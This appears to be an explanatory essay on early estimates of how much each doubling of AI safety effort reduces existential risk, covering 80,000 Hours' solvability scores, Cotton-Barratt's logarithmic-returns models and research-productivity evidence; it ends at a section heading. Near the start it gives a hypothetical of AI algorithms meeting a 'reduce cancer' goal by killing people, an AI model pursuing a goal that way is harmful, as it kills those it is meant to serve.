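# Logarithmic returns to AI safety research: the 2013–2018 predictions compared with the field's later growth

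## The early doubling estimates and the question they raise

AI safety research is work on preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. The most serious concern is existential risk, which 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, describes in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022) as the risk of human extinction or "an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity".

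Between 2013 and 2018, several researchers tried to estimate the value of AI safety research. They often used doubling estimates, which claim that doubling the effort on a problem solves a stated percentage of it or removes that percentage of the risk. 80,000 Hours put the figure at around 1% in 2017, and others have suggested 5–10%. The field has since doubled several times, so if the estimates were sound, a roughly predictable share of the problem should now be solved.

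Robert Wiblin, who wrote 80,000 Hours' 2017 profile of the problem, explains alignment with an invented drug company. The company gives its algorithms the goal of reducing the incidence of cancer. They produce a compound that does well in early tests and that everyone comes to use. Years later it releases a toxin that kills everyone with traces of the compound in their body. This meets the stated goal, because people who die early do not develop cancer, but it is not a result anyone wanted.

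### Why people wanted a number

By Wiblin's count, fewer than 100 people worked directly on AI safety in 2017. A mathematician thinking of joining them had to choose between this work and work on, say, malaria, and a donor faced the same choice. 80,000 Hours argues in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* that the choice of problem may matter more than any other decision to how much good a career does.

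Health economists can calculate from the records of past programmes how many years of healthy life another million dollars would buy. AI safety had no such records, since the catastrophe lay in the future and no one had a solution with a known cost. 80,000 Hours lists original research among the cases where ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis is extremely hard, because no one knows how long a discovery will take.

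Funders were in the same position. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, created the first version of the framework that 80,000 Hours later developed. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, the funder explains that it judges a cause partly by its importance, meaning how many people it affects and how deeply, and that it takes extreme scenarios seriously even when they are unlikely. That test heavily favours AI risk, but it doesn't show whether another grant would change anything. The Global Priorities Project, with which the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt was affiliated, proposed to fill this gap by modelling the marginal cost-effectiveness of AI safety work and using the model to make recommendations for the field and for policy-makers.

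"Marginal" here means the effect of the next person or dollar. It is easy to calculate the average effect by mistake. Jordan Taylor's *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* (2022) assumed a 10% chance that the whole research community would avert disaster in the scenarios where its work mattered, and divided that by the number of people in the community. A commenter pointed out that this gives the average contribution. The commenter argued that a field of 500 people probably has well over half the chance of success of a field of 1,000, so the second 500 add less than the first. Taylor agreed and added a correction to the spreadsheet.

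### Why they asked about doublings

The forum post *How much does work in AI safety help the world* introduced an online calculator for estimating the probability that joining the field would avert an existential catastrophe. The post's author had told Cotton-Barratt that they had no good way to estimate this. Cotton-Barratt had a rough method, related to one in his *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), that replaces the question with several others. The user first estimates the total existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do. The user then estimates how large the research community will be by the time such systems exist, and what percentage of the bad scenarios would be averted by doubling it.

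Suppose the risk is 5%, the community has 1,000 people, and doubling the community would remove 1% of the risk. The risk would then fall by 0.05 percentage points, or about one in two million for each of the 1,000 additional people. Few people could have reached this figure by intuition, or confidently explained why it should not be one in two hundred million.

One reader objected that the method had only replaced one baffling question with two. The reply in the comments was that the new questions are still hard, but that it is much easier to judge what range of answers is reasonable, and the reader conceded that this was a real gain. According to the post, the result should be accurate only to within a few orders of magnitude. That is very imprecise, but so is the threshold the post compares it with, which is about one in ten billion. Fewer than ten billion people are alive, and together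 they may have a large influence over the future. If a career in AI safety has a much lower chance than one in ten billion of averting catastrophe, there are probably better ways for a person to use their share of that influence.

80,000 Hours had a further reason for thinking in proportions, which was that it wanted to compare very different problems on one scale. It splits the value of an extra unit of effort into factors that multiply together:

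good done per extra unit = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort per extra unit)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is true by construction. It is useful because people can estimate its parts separately. The first part is the scale of the problem, the second is its solvability, which others call tractability, and the third is its neglectedness, which is one divided by the effort already going in. Another $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million, but a 0.01% increase for a field that spends $10 billion. Cotton-Barratt (2016) presented the same factorisation in a talk, and noted that perpetual motion machines are neglected and would be wonderful to have, but are still a bad thing to work on. 80,000 Hours had earlier scored solvability qualitatively. In February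 2017, it redefined solvability as the percentage of a problem that a doubling of resources would be expected to solve (*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*).

### Logarithmic returns

A percentage per doubling is most useful if it stays the same as a field grows. It does if returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of total effort brings the same gain. If going from 10 people to 20 gains one unit of progress, so does going from 100 to 200. The second step takes ten times as many new people, so each adds about a tenth as much. The eleventh person adds about 0.14 of a unit, and the hundred-and-first about 0.014.

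If each doubling of effort gains *s*, then raising effort from *A* to *B* gains *s* × log₂(*B*/*A*). Only the ratio of *B* to *A* matters, so the formula works for both dollars and researchers. A field that grows from 100 people to 1,600 has doubled four times and gained 4*s*. Its next recruit adds about a sixteenth as much as a recruit did at the start. The formula predicts this decline, so the decline is not evidence that the original estimate was too high.

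Diminishing returns are a familiar idea. Cotton-Barratt's example is that writing the first book on superintelligence matters much more than writing the hundred-and-first. The claim that returns are logarithmic is more specific, and he derived it from our ignorance of how hard the problems are. He proposed it as an approximation and warned that it can break down near the beginning or end of a field.

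Some people doubted that any smooth curve fits this kind of work. Another commenter on Taylor's post thought it extraordinarily hard to determine how talent turns into results, and could easily imagine stretches where returns increase. On a logarithmic curve, going from one researcher to a hundred is about seven doublings, each adding the same small gain. Someone who thinks that one brilliant researcher will fail alone, but that an organisation with the right mix of people might succeed, would not expect that pattern. 80,000 Hours allows that returns might increase at very small scales, but regards diminishing returns as the norm and a logarithmic decline as the most likely form.

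### What the percentage measures

"One per cent of the risk" can mean a relative or an absolute reduction. Wiblin estimates that a doubling would reduce the existing risk by around 1% in relative terms, which would take a risk of 5% down to 4.95%. An absolute reduction of one percentage point would take it down to 4%, a drop twenty times as large. Because the estimate is relative, two people can agree on it and still disagree widely about what the work is worth. For someone who puts the risk at 50%, a doubling removes half a percentage point, ten times the benefit it has for someone who puts the risk at 5%.

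80,000 Hours' definition also refers to the fraction of the *remaining* problem, so successive gains compound. Three doublings that each solve 10% of what remains leave 72.9% of the problem rather than 70%. At 1% per doubling, the difference is too small to matter.

The number of doublings also depends on whether effort is measured annually or cumulatively. 80,000 Hours scores a field by its annual effort, in yearly spending or full-time staff. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper uses cumulative effort, the sum of all resources that go into the problem before the solution is needed. A field that spends $10 million every year for sixteen years has doubled its cumulative spending four times, from $10 million to $160 million, while its annual spending has not doubled once. The choice matters less during steady exponential growth. If annual spending doubles every year, cumulative spending goes 1, 3,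 7, 15 and soon doubles at nearly the same pace.

Cotton-Barratt's total includes future work as well as past work, so users of the calculator have to estimate the eventual size of the community. A commenter on the calculator argued that this undervalued early researchers, because adding people later cannot always make up for lost time. The respondent agreed that the model leaves something out but guessed that the error was less than a factor of ten, because whatever makes the field larger at the end has probably made it larger along the way too.

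Both kinds of total usually cover only direct effort, meaning money or labour spent with the intention of solving the problem. Plenty of useful work is indirect. For example, 80,000 Hours suggests that most progress against ageing probably comes from biomedical research with other purposes. The organisation leaves indirect work out of the total and adjusts the solvability score for it, because doubling a small direct effort achieves less when others have already tried many of the promising approaches.

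The last ambiguity is whether each doubling brings steady progress or a chance of a breakthrough. Handing out bednets reduces malaria bit by bit, whereas a research programme for a new vaccine might achieve nothing or might remove much of the problem at once. 80,000 Hours scores by expected value, so a 10% chance of solving all of a problem gets the same score as a certain solution of 10% of it. This is a reasonable approximation for a donor deciding where to give, but it makes the estimate hard to check afterwards. If each doubling reliably solves a tenth of the problem, the progress should be visible. If each doubling instead has a one-in-ten chance of solving the whole problem, then nine times out of ten there will be no solution, and the estimate may still have been correct.

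None of the percentages came from measurement. 80,000 Hours says that solvability is typically the hardest of its factors to score, and that scores for problems needing new techniques usually rest on judgement calls. The practice continued in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a career calculator that a university student published in 2026, which assumes by default that each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts the risk by 5% in relative terms. The student writes that this is the input they are least confident about and that nobody has measured it.

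The growth of the field allows a rough check of these estimates. Combining an estimated percentage per doubling with the number of times the relevant effort has doubled since the estimate gives a predicted amount of progress, which can be compared with the evidence on how far alignment has come. After four doublings, for example, an estimate of 1% predicts that about 4% of the problem has been solved, and an estimate of 10% predicts about a third. The larger prediction is much easier to test. A gain of 4% could go unnoticed because the whole problem can only be measured loosely, but solving a third of it should show up in how AI systems behave or in what researchers believe about the risk, provided that progress is gradual.

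## Why returns to research were expected to be logarithmic

The rule that every doubling of research effort brings the same gain comes mainly from essays on research in general that Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2014 and 2015. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt asks how hard it is to build an economical fusion reactor, settle the Goldbach conjecture in number theory, produce a machine superintelligence, or write down a concrete description of human values. He thought nobody could answer these questions even to the nearest factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but planners could estimate the cost fairly well.

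He gave one argument about research on a single problem and another about a field of many problems. Both imply logarithmic returns, but what people should observe during the work differs between them.

### A single problem

Cotton-Barratt assumes that researchers solve a problem once their total effort reaches some amount *D*, which he calls the problem's difficulty, and achieve nothing before that. Real research involves more luck, but he expects the simplification to make little difference. He intends the argument for one-off problems that don't resemble others of known difficulty. It isn't needed for repetitive work such as proofreading, where the time for a 100,000-word book is fairly predictable from the time for a few pages.

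Since nobody knows *D* beforehand, people have to spread their belief over a range of values. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt counts someone as seriously ignorant if, for every amount *X*, they give *D* at most a 30% chance of lying between *X* and 10*X*. Such a person's probability curve for *D*, plotted against the logarithm of effort, will be wide and fairly smooth. He approximates it with a flat line from *x*, the smallest effort that might plausibly be enough, to *y*, the largest that might be needed. This is a log-uniform distribution, on which *D* is as likely to lie between 100 and 200 as between 1,000 and 2,000. The fit is crude, but in his example the flat line is never off by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

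The chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* is then the share of the range that the work has covered, measured in logarithms:

chance of success by *z* = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 10,240 person-years to solve, a range of ten doublings, and each doubling is equally likely to bring success. Going from 10 to 20 person-years then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, as does going from 5,120 to 10,240. After three doublings, at 80 person-years, the chance is 30%.

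Differentiating the formula gives the value of one more unit of effort:

chance of success from one more unit at *z* = 1 / (*zw*), where *w* = ln(*y*/*x*)

In the example, *w* is about 6.9. After 80 person-years of work, one more person-year adds about 0.18 percentage points to the chance of success. After 640 person-years, it adds about 0.02, an eighth as much, because eight times as much work has already been done.

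The test for ignorance also limits the probability that one doubling of research will solve the problem. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling covers about 30% of the distance from *X* to 10*X*. If that whole distance holds at most 30% of the probability, spread evenly on that scale, a doubling holds at most about 9%. Someone who assigns a much higher probability to the next doubling is claiming to know roughly how hard the problem is.

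Small percentages need a different explanation. If success were certain somewhere in the range, a 1% chance per doubling would require a range of 100 doublings, with the upper limit about 10³⁰ times the lower one. Few people believe anything like that about a research problem. It is more natural to get 1% by doubting that the problem can be solved at all. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, allows for this by writing the chance of success from another unit of effort as *k*/*z*, where

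*k* = *p* / ln(*y*/*z*)

Here *z* is the effort spent so far and *p* is the probability that researchers will succeed before total effort reaches *y*. The chance of success in the next doubling is *p* divided by the number of doublings between *z* and *y*. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so someone who estimates a 10% chance of success within a thousand times the present effort should expect about a 1% chance from the next doubling. Cotton-Barratt's own examples are more optimistic. A problem with an even chance of being solved within a thousand times the present effort has a 5% chance per doubling, and one with a two-thirds chance within a hundred times the present effort has a 10% chance per doubling.

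Cotton-Barratt identified *k* with tractability, and argued that it usually matters less than the size of a problem or its neglectedness. The upper limit *y* is the hardest quantity to guess, but it enters the formula only through its logarithm, so a bad guess has a limited effect on the result. For fusion, he assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion from a solution, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times its level so far. Under a simplified version of his model, each extra dollar is then worth about $22. If total spending had to reach 10,000 times its level so far for the same chance of success, each extra dollar would still be worth about $11.

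Tractability can still be very low for other reasons. A perpetual motion machine, for example, has a *p* close to zero. Sending people to other stars may be possible one day, but he treats it as unsolvable for now, so work on it has not yet reached the range where success is plausible. He adds a separate correction factor for cases like this.

The model was still in use in 2024, when *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* applied it to important problems where a partial solution is worth nothing. A person who was certain of *D* would see no value in contributing unless they expected everyone else to stop just short of it. If their beliefs about *D* instead spanned several orders of magnitude, any extra effort would have some chance of being what solves the problem.

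### Learning from failure

The 10% in the example is a forecast made before the work begins. Researchers who have spent *z* without success know that *D* is larger than *z*. They should discard the part of the range below *z* and spread their belief over what is left, which raises the chance of success from one more unit of effort to

1 / (*z* × (ln *y* − ln *z*))

After three failed doublings out of ten, the fourth has a one-in-seven chance of success, up from one in ten. After nine failures, the tenth is certain to succeed, which is an artefact of assuming a sharp upper limit.

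The increase is much smaller for someone who doubted from the start that the problem was solvable. If they gave the ten doublings a combined 10% chance of solving it, or 1% each, then after four failures they should give the fifth about 1.04%. The failures mostly strengthen their suspicion that none of the ten will solve it.

Cotton-Barratt compares this with a model for people who know nothing at all about the scale of the problem. Their beliefs should have the same shape whether they count effort in hours or in centuries, which means that the beliefs follow a power law. Once they take account of the failures so far, they are left with a Pareto distribution, on which

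chance of success from one more unit after *z* = *α*/*z*

The constant *α* determines how quickly the probability falls at high difficulties. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) had proposed this distribution in *Predicting AGI* to estimate when researchers would have a clear path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

They justified this partly by a connection with Laplace's rule of succession. In its simplest form, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures and no successes. The chance declines because a long run of failures is evidence that each attempt was unlikely to work. For large *n*, it is close to 1/*n*, which is the Pareto formula with *α* = 1. This implies about a 50% chance of success each time the number of attempts doubles, so estimates of 1% or 10% per doubling are far more pessimistic.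 Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* later used a related approach to estimate when AGI will arrive, based on the inputs to AI research and the fact that no one had built AGI by the end of 2020.

Under a Pareto distribution, the chance of success in the next doubling is 1 − 2^(−*α*), however many doublings have already failed. A 1% chance corresponds to an *α* of about 0.0145, and a 10% chance to about 0.152. Each doubling therefore multiplies the chance that the problem is still unsolved by the same factor, whereas under a log-uniform distribution each doubling adds the same amount to the total chance of success. The table gives the chance, judged at the outset, that researchers will have solved the problem after a given number of doublings.

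| Doublings | 1% each, log-uniform | 1% each, Pareto | 10% each, log-uniform | 10% each, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 4% | 3.9% | 40% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% | 100% | 65.1% |

80,000 Hours' definition of solvability, as a fraction of the *remaining* problem, follows the Pareto pattern.

Cotton-Barratt had reservations about the Pareto model because it treats every problem as solvable in the end and always gives some chance of success in the next minute, even when researchers can see that they are nowhere near a solution. He also thought that people would find it easier to estimate how much effort a problem might take than to choose a value for *α*. The log-uniform model also gives some chance of immediate success, although everyone knows that another $100 spent on fusion today will not produce a reactor today. He argued that this matters little in practice,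 because extra money now is meant to bring an eventual solution closer.

### A field of many problems

In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt turned to areas that contain many separate problems, such as a research field, a programme of political lobbying or an industry that makes one improvement after another. He made three assumptions about such areas:

- The difficulties of the problems are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude.
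- Harder problems are, on the whole, neither more nor less valuable to solve than easier ones.
- No single discovery is worth far more than the next best.

A hypothetical field might have ten problems that take about 1 person-year each, ten that take about 10, and ten that take about 100. Solving the first group would take about 10 person-years, the second 100 and the third 1,000. If a problem's value is unrelated to its difficulty, each group is worth about the same. Total effort therefore has to grow roughly tenfold for each further gain of the same size, and on average each doubling of effort yields roughly the same benefit.

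This calculation assumes that researchers solve the easiest problems first, as they might if they knew each problem's difficulty but not its value. If they knew both, they would start with the problems that had the highest ratio of benefit to effort. That ratio would still vary over several orders of magnitude, so returns would again be roughly logarithmic for a long middle period. If they knew neither, they might divide their effort equally among the unsolved problems. Cotton-Barratt expected real fields to fall between complete knowledge and complete ignorance.

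He tested the case of complete ignorance in a spreadsheet. It had 100 problems of equal value, the easiest taking 1 unit of effort and each of the others taking 1.05 times as much as the one before, so that the hardest took about 125 units. Extending his set-up over a series of doublings gives these totals:

| Total effort | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all worked on at once |
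|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 1 |
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 400 | 62 | 33 |
| 800 | 76 | 51 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 73 |
| 3,200 | 100 | 100 |

When researchers take the easiest problems first, they solve 13 or 14 more problems with each doubling of effort from 100 to 1,600 units, so returns are very close to logarithmic. They solve only ten more in the final doubling because the field runs out of problems.

When researchers work on every problem at once, later doublings of effort solve more problems than earlier ones. Cotton-Barratt found that between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, the value of an extra unit fell by a factor of only 1.4, whereas with logarithmic returns it would fall by a factor of 2. With 200 problems, spread over a wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9. He doubted the discrepancy would matter much in practice. It arises because researchers concentrate on fewer problems as they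 solve the others, while most real fields discover new questions as they grow. He suggested the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematical project with a definite end, as a possible exception.

The argument about fields implies smooth progress that people can observe. For a single problem, the logarithm describes only what people should expect beforehand, and actual progress would stay flat until the solution arrived and then jump. If each doubling has a 10% chance of solving the problem on the log-uniform model, four doublings have a 60% chance of producing nothing, and at 1% per doubling that chance is 96%. In a field that meets Cotton-Barratt's assumptions, four doublings should produce four roughly equal batches of solved problems.

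Dividing a large problem into smaller questions is not enough to make it a field of this kind. Cotton-Barratt warned that one of the questions may contain almost all of the difficulty, so answering the others would help very little. His argument about fields avoids this difficulty because each solution to a problem in the field is valuable whether or not the others are solved.

### Where the rule breaks down

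The spreadsheet results support Cotton-Barratt's warning about the beginning and end of a field. Even when the easiest problems come first, going from 10 to 20 units solves only six problems, fewer than half as many as a later doubling. At the end, further effort has no effect because every problem has been solved.

The minimum or maximum effort needed to solve a single problem is sometimes known. If a project needs a breakthrough of unknown difficulty followed by 1,000 units of routine work, doubling the effort from 100 units to 200 has no chance of completing it. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units and researchers are looking for a shortcut, returns might be roughly logarithmic for a while, but the chance of success would jump sharply at around 100,000 units.

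Logarithmic returns also depend on his other assumptions. Gains will shrink from one doubling to the next if the easiest discoveries are also the most valuable, which he accepted is sometimes the case, and grow if the hardest are the most valuable. If one discovery is worth much more than all the others, a field will behave like a single problem, with a sudden jump when researchers make that discovery.

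Other kinds of search can also have logarithmic returns. The forum post *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers generating many proposals and keeping the best. The expected quality of the best proposal grows at most logarithmically with the number generated, unless the distribution of quality has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely good proposals are not very rare. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best proposal improves even more slowly, as the square root of the logarithm. The post also considers planning as a search through a branching tree of options. Each further step multiplies the number of branches, so if every step is worth the same, the gains from planning grow logarithmically with effort.

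These examples make logarithmic returns seem less like a peculiarity of Cotton-Barratt's model. But the post acknowledges that much depends on assuming equal gains at each level, and that a model in which researchers try the most promising ideas first comes close to assuming its conclusion. Cotton-Barratt's model is open to a similar objection, because logarithmic returns follow almost immediately from its assumption that difficulty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Whether the difficulty of real problems is spread that way is an empirical question.

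### Evidence from other fields

Cotton-Barratt wanted both theoretical and empirical support for the logarithmic rule. His guide to the series, *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, says that having both gives more confidence in the rule and a better idea of when to apply it to new areas. It calls the logarithm a reasonable first approximation in many cases. His evidence in *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) came from drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research.

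Showing that returns diminish is much easier than showing that they are logarithmic. With logarithmic returns, a hundredfold increase in cumulative effort makes each extra unit of effort a hundredth as productive. If output instead grew with the square root of cumulative effort, the same increase would make each extra unit a tenth as productive. Returns diminish in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring both the decline in productivity and the growth in total effort.

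Writing for the OECD, Scannell reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. This would fit a logarithm if cumulative spending had grown about a hundredfold over the same period, but the decline alone shows only that returns diminished. The trend also broke around 2010, when approvals per dollar rose modestly, partly because companies turned towards rare diseases. Drugs for rare diseases can help fewer patients, so the benefit to patients per dollar may not have risen as much as approvals per dollar did.

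A more direct test comes from the history of science. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested it against publication data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The data supported Rescher's principle except in the disciplines' early phases, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. Under a square-root law, each doubling of effort multiplies total output by about 1.4, so the gain per doubling keeps growing. If other young fields behave the same way, a logarithm will underestimate how much they gain from their early growth.

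However, Wagner-Döbler found that the relationship between the growth in researchers and the growth in first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly, which he attributed to cycles in scientific progress. Returns also depended on how he measured output, and were constant or even increasing when he looked at new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics.

The best-known recent study of research productivity is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared growth with the amount of research that produced it. For Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, they found that research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. EIG, an American think tank, summarises this as an eighteenfold rise since 1971 in the research needed to keep Moore's law going. Research productivity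 fell by about 5% a year for seed yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease.

Moore's law supports logarithmic returns if each doubling of the transistor count is treated as an equal step of progress, because the doublings came at a steady pace while research effort grew exponentially. The returns are not logarithmic if progress is measured by the transistor count itself. Doubling every two years for forty years multiplies the count about a million times, far more than research effort increased.

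Experience curves have the same ambiguity. They describe how the cost of making a product falls as manufacturers gain experience, often by a fixed percentage for each doubling of cumulative production. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, a cost of $100 drops to $80, then $64, then about $51, so the savings shrink from $20 to $16 to about $13. Alignment has no agreed unit of progress, so "a fixed share of the problem per doubling" could mean a share of the original problem or a share of what remains, and the shape of the curve depends on which is meant.

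Economists usually model research with an equation that does not assume logarithmic returns. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting it to data. In this equation, known as the Jones law of motion, *A* is the level of technology, *I* is the current research effort, and *θ*, *β* and *λ* are constants:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*

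The left-hand side is the growth rate of technology. The larger *β* is, the harder growth becomes to sustain as technology advances. Doubling the number of researchers doubles growth at any given moment if *λ* is 1, and less than doubles it if *λ* is below 1. When *λ* is 1 and *β* is positive, the equation implies that *A* eventually becomes proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power 1/*β*. Each doubling of cumulative effort then multiplies technology by the same factor, which is about 1.4 if *β* is 2. Progress is therefore logarithmic in effort only if it is measured in percentage improvements, as with Moore's law.

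The earlier studies that Erdil and colleagues review point to two kinds of diminishing returns. Progress becomes somewhat harder as ideas accumulate, and adding researchers at the same time brings fairly strong diminishing returns, partly because they get in each other's way. Cotton-Barratt's formulas leave out the second effect because they count a unit of effort the same whenever someone supplies it. A thousand people working for one year would supply the same cumulative effort as a hundred people working for ten years, but they would probably achieve less.

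Progress can also be uneven in fields where it is measured unusually well. Erdil and colleagues measured how the computing power that the chess program Stockfish needed to reach a given standard of play fell from 2013 to 2024. Most improvements were gradual, but there was a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish's developers introduced neural networks. A smooth curve might fit the long-run trend but be badly wrong about a particular doubling.

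Measuring research effort is harder still. For a chess program, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. When a field is new, the narrower count often grows much faster because it starts from a smaller base. The same progress is then spread over more doublings, so each doubling appears to achieve less. Progress may also depend on work in neighbouring fields or on better equipment. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but they could not compile a record of all the relevant research, which ranged from electric generators to LEDs. They reported only the cases they were most confident in.

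The data are often too weak to establish even that more research produces faster progress. Erdil and colleagues say that, in many practical cases, no available measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than setting *λ* to zero, which would mean that effort made no difference. They attribute this to the difficulty of measurement and do not conclude that research is useless. But data this weak cannot distinguish a logarithm from a square root or another curve with diminishing returns.

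AI can also change the returns to research spending, an effect the economist Benjamin Jones models in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. The effect depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the research. If AI makes each researcher more productive, a field can achieve more without adding staff, and a count of its researchers won't include the increase in effective effort.

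## How much of the problem one doubling was said to solve

The argument for logarithmic returns does not determine how much each doubling achieves. A field that solves 1% of its problem with every doubling has logarithmic returns, and so does one that solves 10%. People who wanted a number for AI safety had to use their own judgement, and they did not all mean the same kind of doubling.

### The 1% estimate

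80,000 Hours scores solvability from 0 to 8. A problem gets 8 points if the organisation expects a doubling of direct effort to solve all of it, 6 points for 10%, 4 points for 1%, and 0 points for 0.01%. Every two points represent a factor of ten, so one point is a factor of about 3.2. When it announced the new definition in 2017, 80,000 Hours wrote that a doubling might reduce the damage from an easy problem by 10–100%, but might solve only another 1% of a problem where progress is slow.

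In his 2017 profile, Wiblin estimated that machine intelligence had a 1% to 10% chance of causing a serious catastrophe within 100 years, and that the field's funding was $10 million a year. He thought doubling the effort would reduce that risk by around 1%. He gave AI 4 points, which put it among the slow problems.

The profile gives no calculation for this figure. Wiblin lists the people 80,000 Hours spoke to, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the donor Jaan Tallinn, the machine learning researcher Jan Leike, and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares. They were among the best-informed people in the field, but Wiblin does not report what percentage any of them would have chosen.

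80,000 Hours' general procedure may help explain why the number is low. The organisation starts by assuming that an intervention isn't very effective, and moves away from that assumption as far as the evidence justifies. It looks for interventions with rigorous evidence behind them, promising ideas that someone could test cheaply, and a good track record in related areas. A young field is bound to do badly on rigorous evidence. Wiblin could report only that researchers had resolved few of the technical issues but understood much better than a few years earlier how intelligent systems can go wrong.

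Elsewhere in the profile, Wiblin was more hopeful than his 1% figure suggests. He expected "quite rapid progress early on" because the easiest and most useful discoveries were still available, and he thought humanity could probably overcome the technical challenge if it put in the effort. But if each doubling removes 1% of the remaining risk, halving the risk takes about 69 doublings, and no field can grow that much. The two views are compatible if returns are much better at some stages than at others, or if most of the remaining risk comes from scenarios in which research makes little difference, for example because developers ignore it.

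The score is also coarse. If 80,000 Hours rounded to the nearest whole point, 4 points could stand for anything from about 0.6% to 1.8%.

Wiblin imagined doubling more than technical research on alignment. His estimate of global spending in 2017, $9 million, covers "research and action" to ensure that people develop machine intelligence safely. The work he recommends includes research on how governments should respond to AI and publicity to make more people concerned about the risk. The 1% therefore applies to doubling all of this work together, and doubling technical research alone could have achieved more or less.

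He also measured the effort mainly in money, although he believed technical research had a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. Doubling the field's budget without finding more researchers would presumably have achieved less than doubling both.

Wiblin also doesn't specify how long the doubling is supposed to last. Because 80,000 Hours measures effort by the year, another $10 million spent in a single year could count as a doubling. A field that stayed at twice its former size for thirty years would spend an extra $300 million, and most people would expect that to reduce the risk more.

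By 2020 the 1% figure had become an argument against the cause. Sadoff, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, called solvability AI's poorest ranking and presented the figure as an admission by 80,000 Hours. The solvability score was 4 out of 8, which on a logarithmic scale is a hundredth of the maximum. Sadoff also objected to the neglectedness score, arguing that "hypothetical catastrophes can only be assigned hypothetical price tags".

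### From the score to one person's effect

80,000 Hours adds its scores for scale, neglectedness and solvability. Because the scores are logarithms, adding them is the same as multiplying the quantities they represent. AI scored 15 for scale, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, a total of 27.

80,000 Hours publishes a table for converting totals into the effect of one more person. At 28 points, an extra person reduces existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, and at 24 points by 0.00001. Each point changes the effect by a factor of about 3.2, so a total of 27 gives roughly 0.0003 percentage points, or one chance in about 316,000 of averting a catastrophe.

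The separate scores lead to the same answer:

1. A scale score of 14 means that solving the problem would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, and a score of 16 means 10 points. A score of 15 is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, at about 3.2 points. This is also the middle of Wiblin's range of 1–10%, measured in the same way.
2. A solvability score of 4 means that doubling the effort removes 1% of this risk, which is about 0.032 percentage points.
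3. A neglectedness score of 8 corresponds to 100 full-time staff. Doubling the effort takes another 100 people, so each of them accounts for about 0.00032 percentage points.

The last step divides the gain equally among the 100 recruits. If returns are logarithmic, the first recruit contributes about 1.4 times the average, or 0.00045 percentage points. This correction is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the scores. 80,000 Hours calls the converted figures extremely approximate and advises readers not to put weight on them.

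80,000 Hours wanted the scores for comparing problems. It is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another when their totals differ by at least 4 points, and treats a difference of 3 or less as a close call. Raising the solvability estimate for AI safety from 1% to 10% would add only 2 points, so 80,000 Hours could have been wrong about solvability by a factor of ten without much effect on its advice. Comparing the estimate with the field's later progress requires much more precision, because 1% and 10% per doubling lead to very different expectations.

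### A calculator without a default

Users of the Global Priorities Project's online calculator chose the percentage themselves, and the post introducing it did not suggest an answer. One reader asked others to share their estimates and reasoning, but much of the discussion was about how hard the questions were. The calculator is therefore evidence of how Cotton-Barratt thought people should approach the question, but not of what he thought the percentage was.

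The calculator also measured a doubling from the community's eventual size, whereas Wiblin measured it from the field's size in 2017. For users who expected the community to reach 1,000 people, one recruit was a thousandth of a doubling instead of a hundredth.

The same percentage reduction per doubling can imply very different effects for one additional person. With a risk of 5%, an eventual community of 1,000 and a 1% reduction, each additional person has about a one in two million chance of averting catastrophe. Wiblin's scores imply a chance about six times as high. His field is a tenth of the size, which raises the chance tenfold, but his scale score implies a risk of only 3.2%, which offsets part of that increase.

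### Whether 1% is too low

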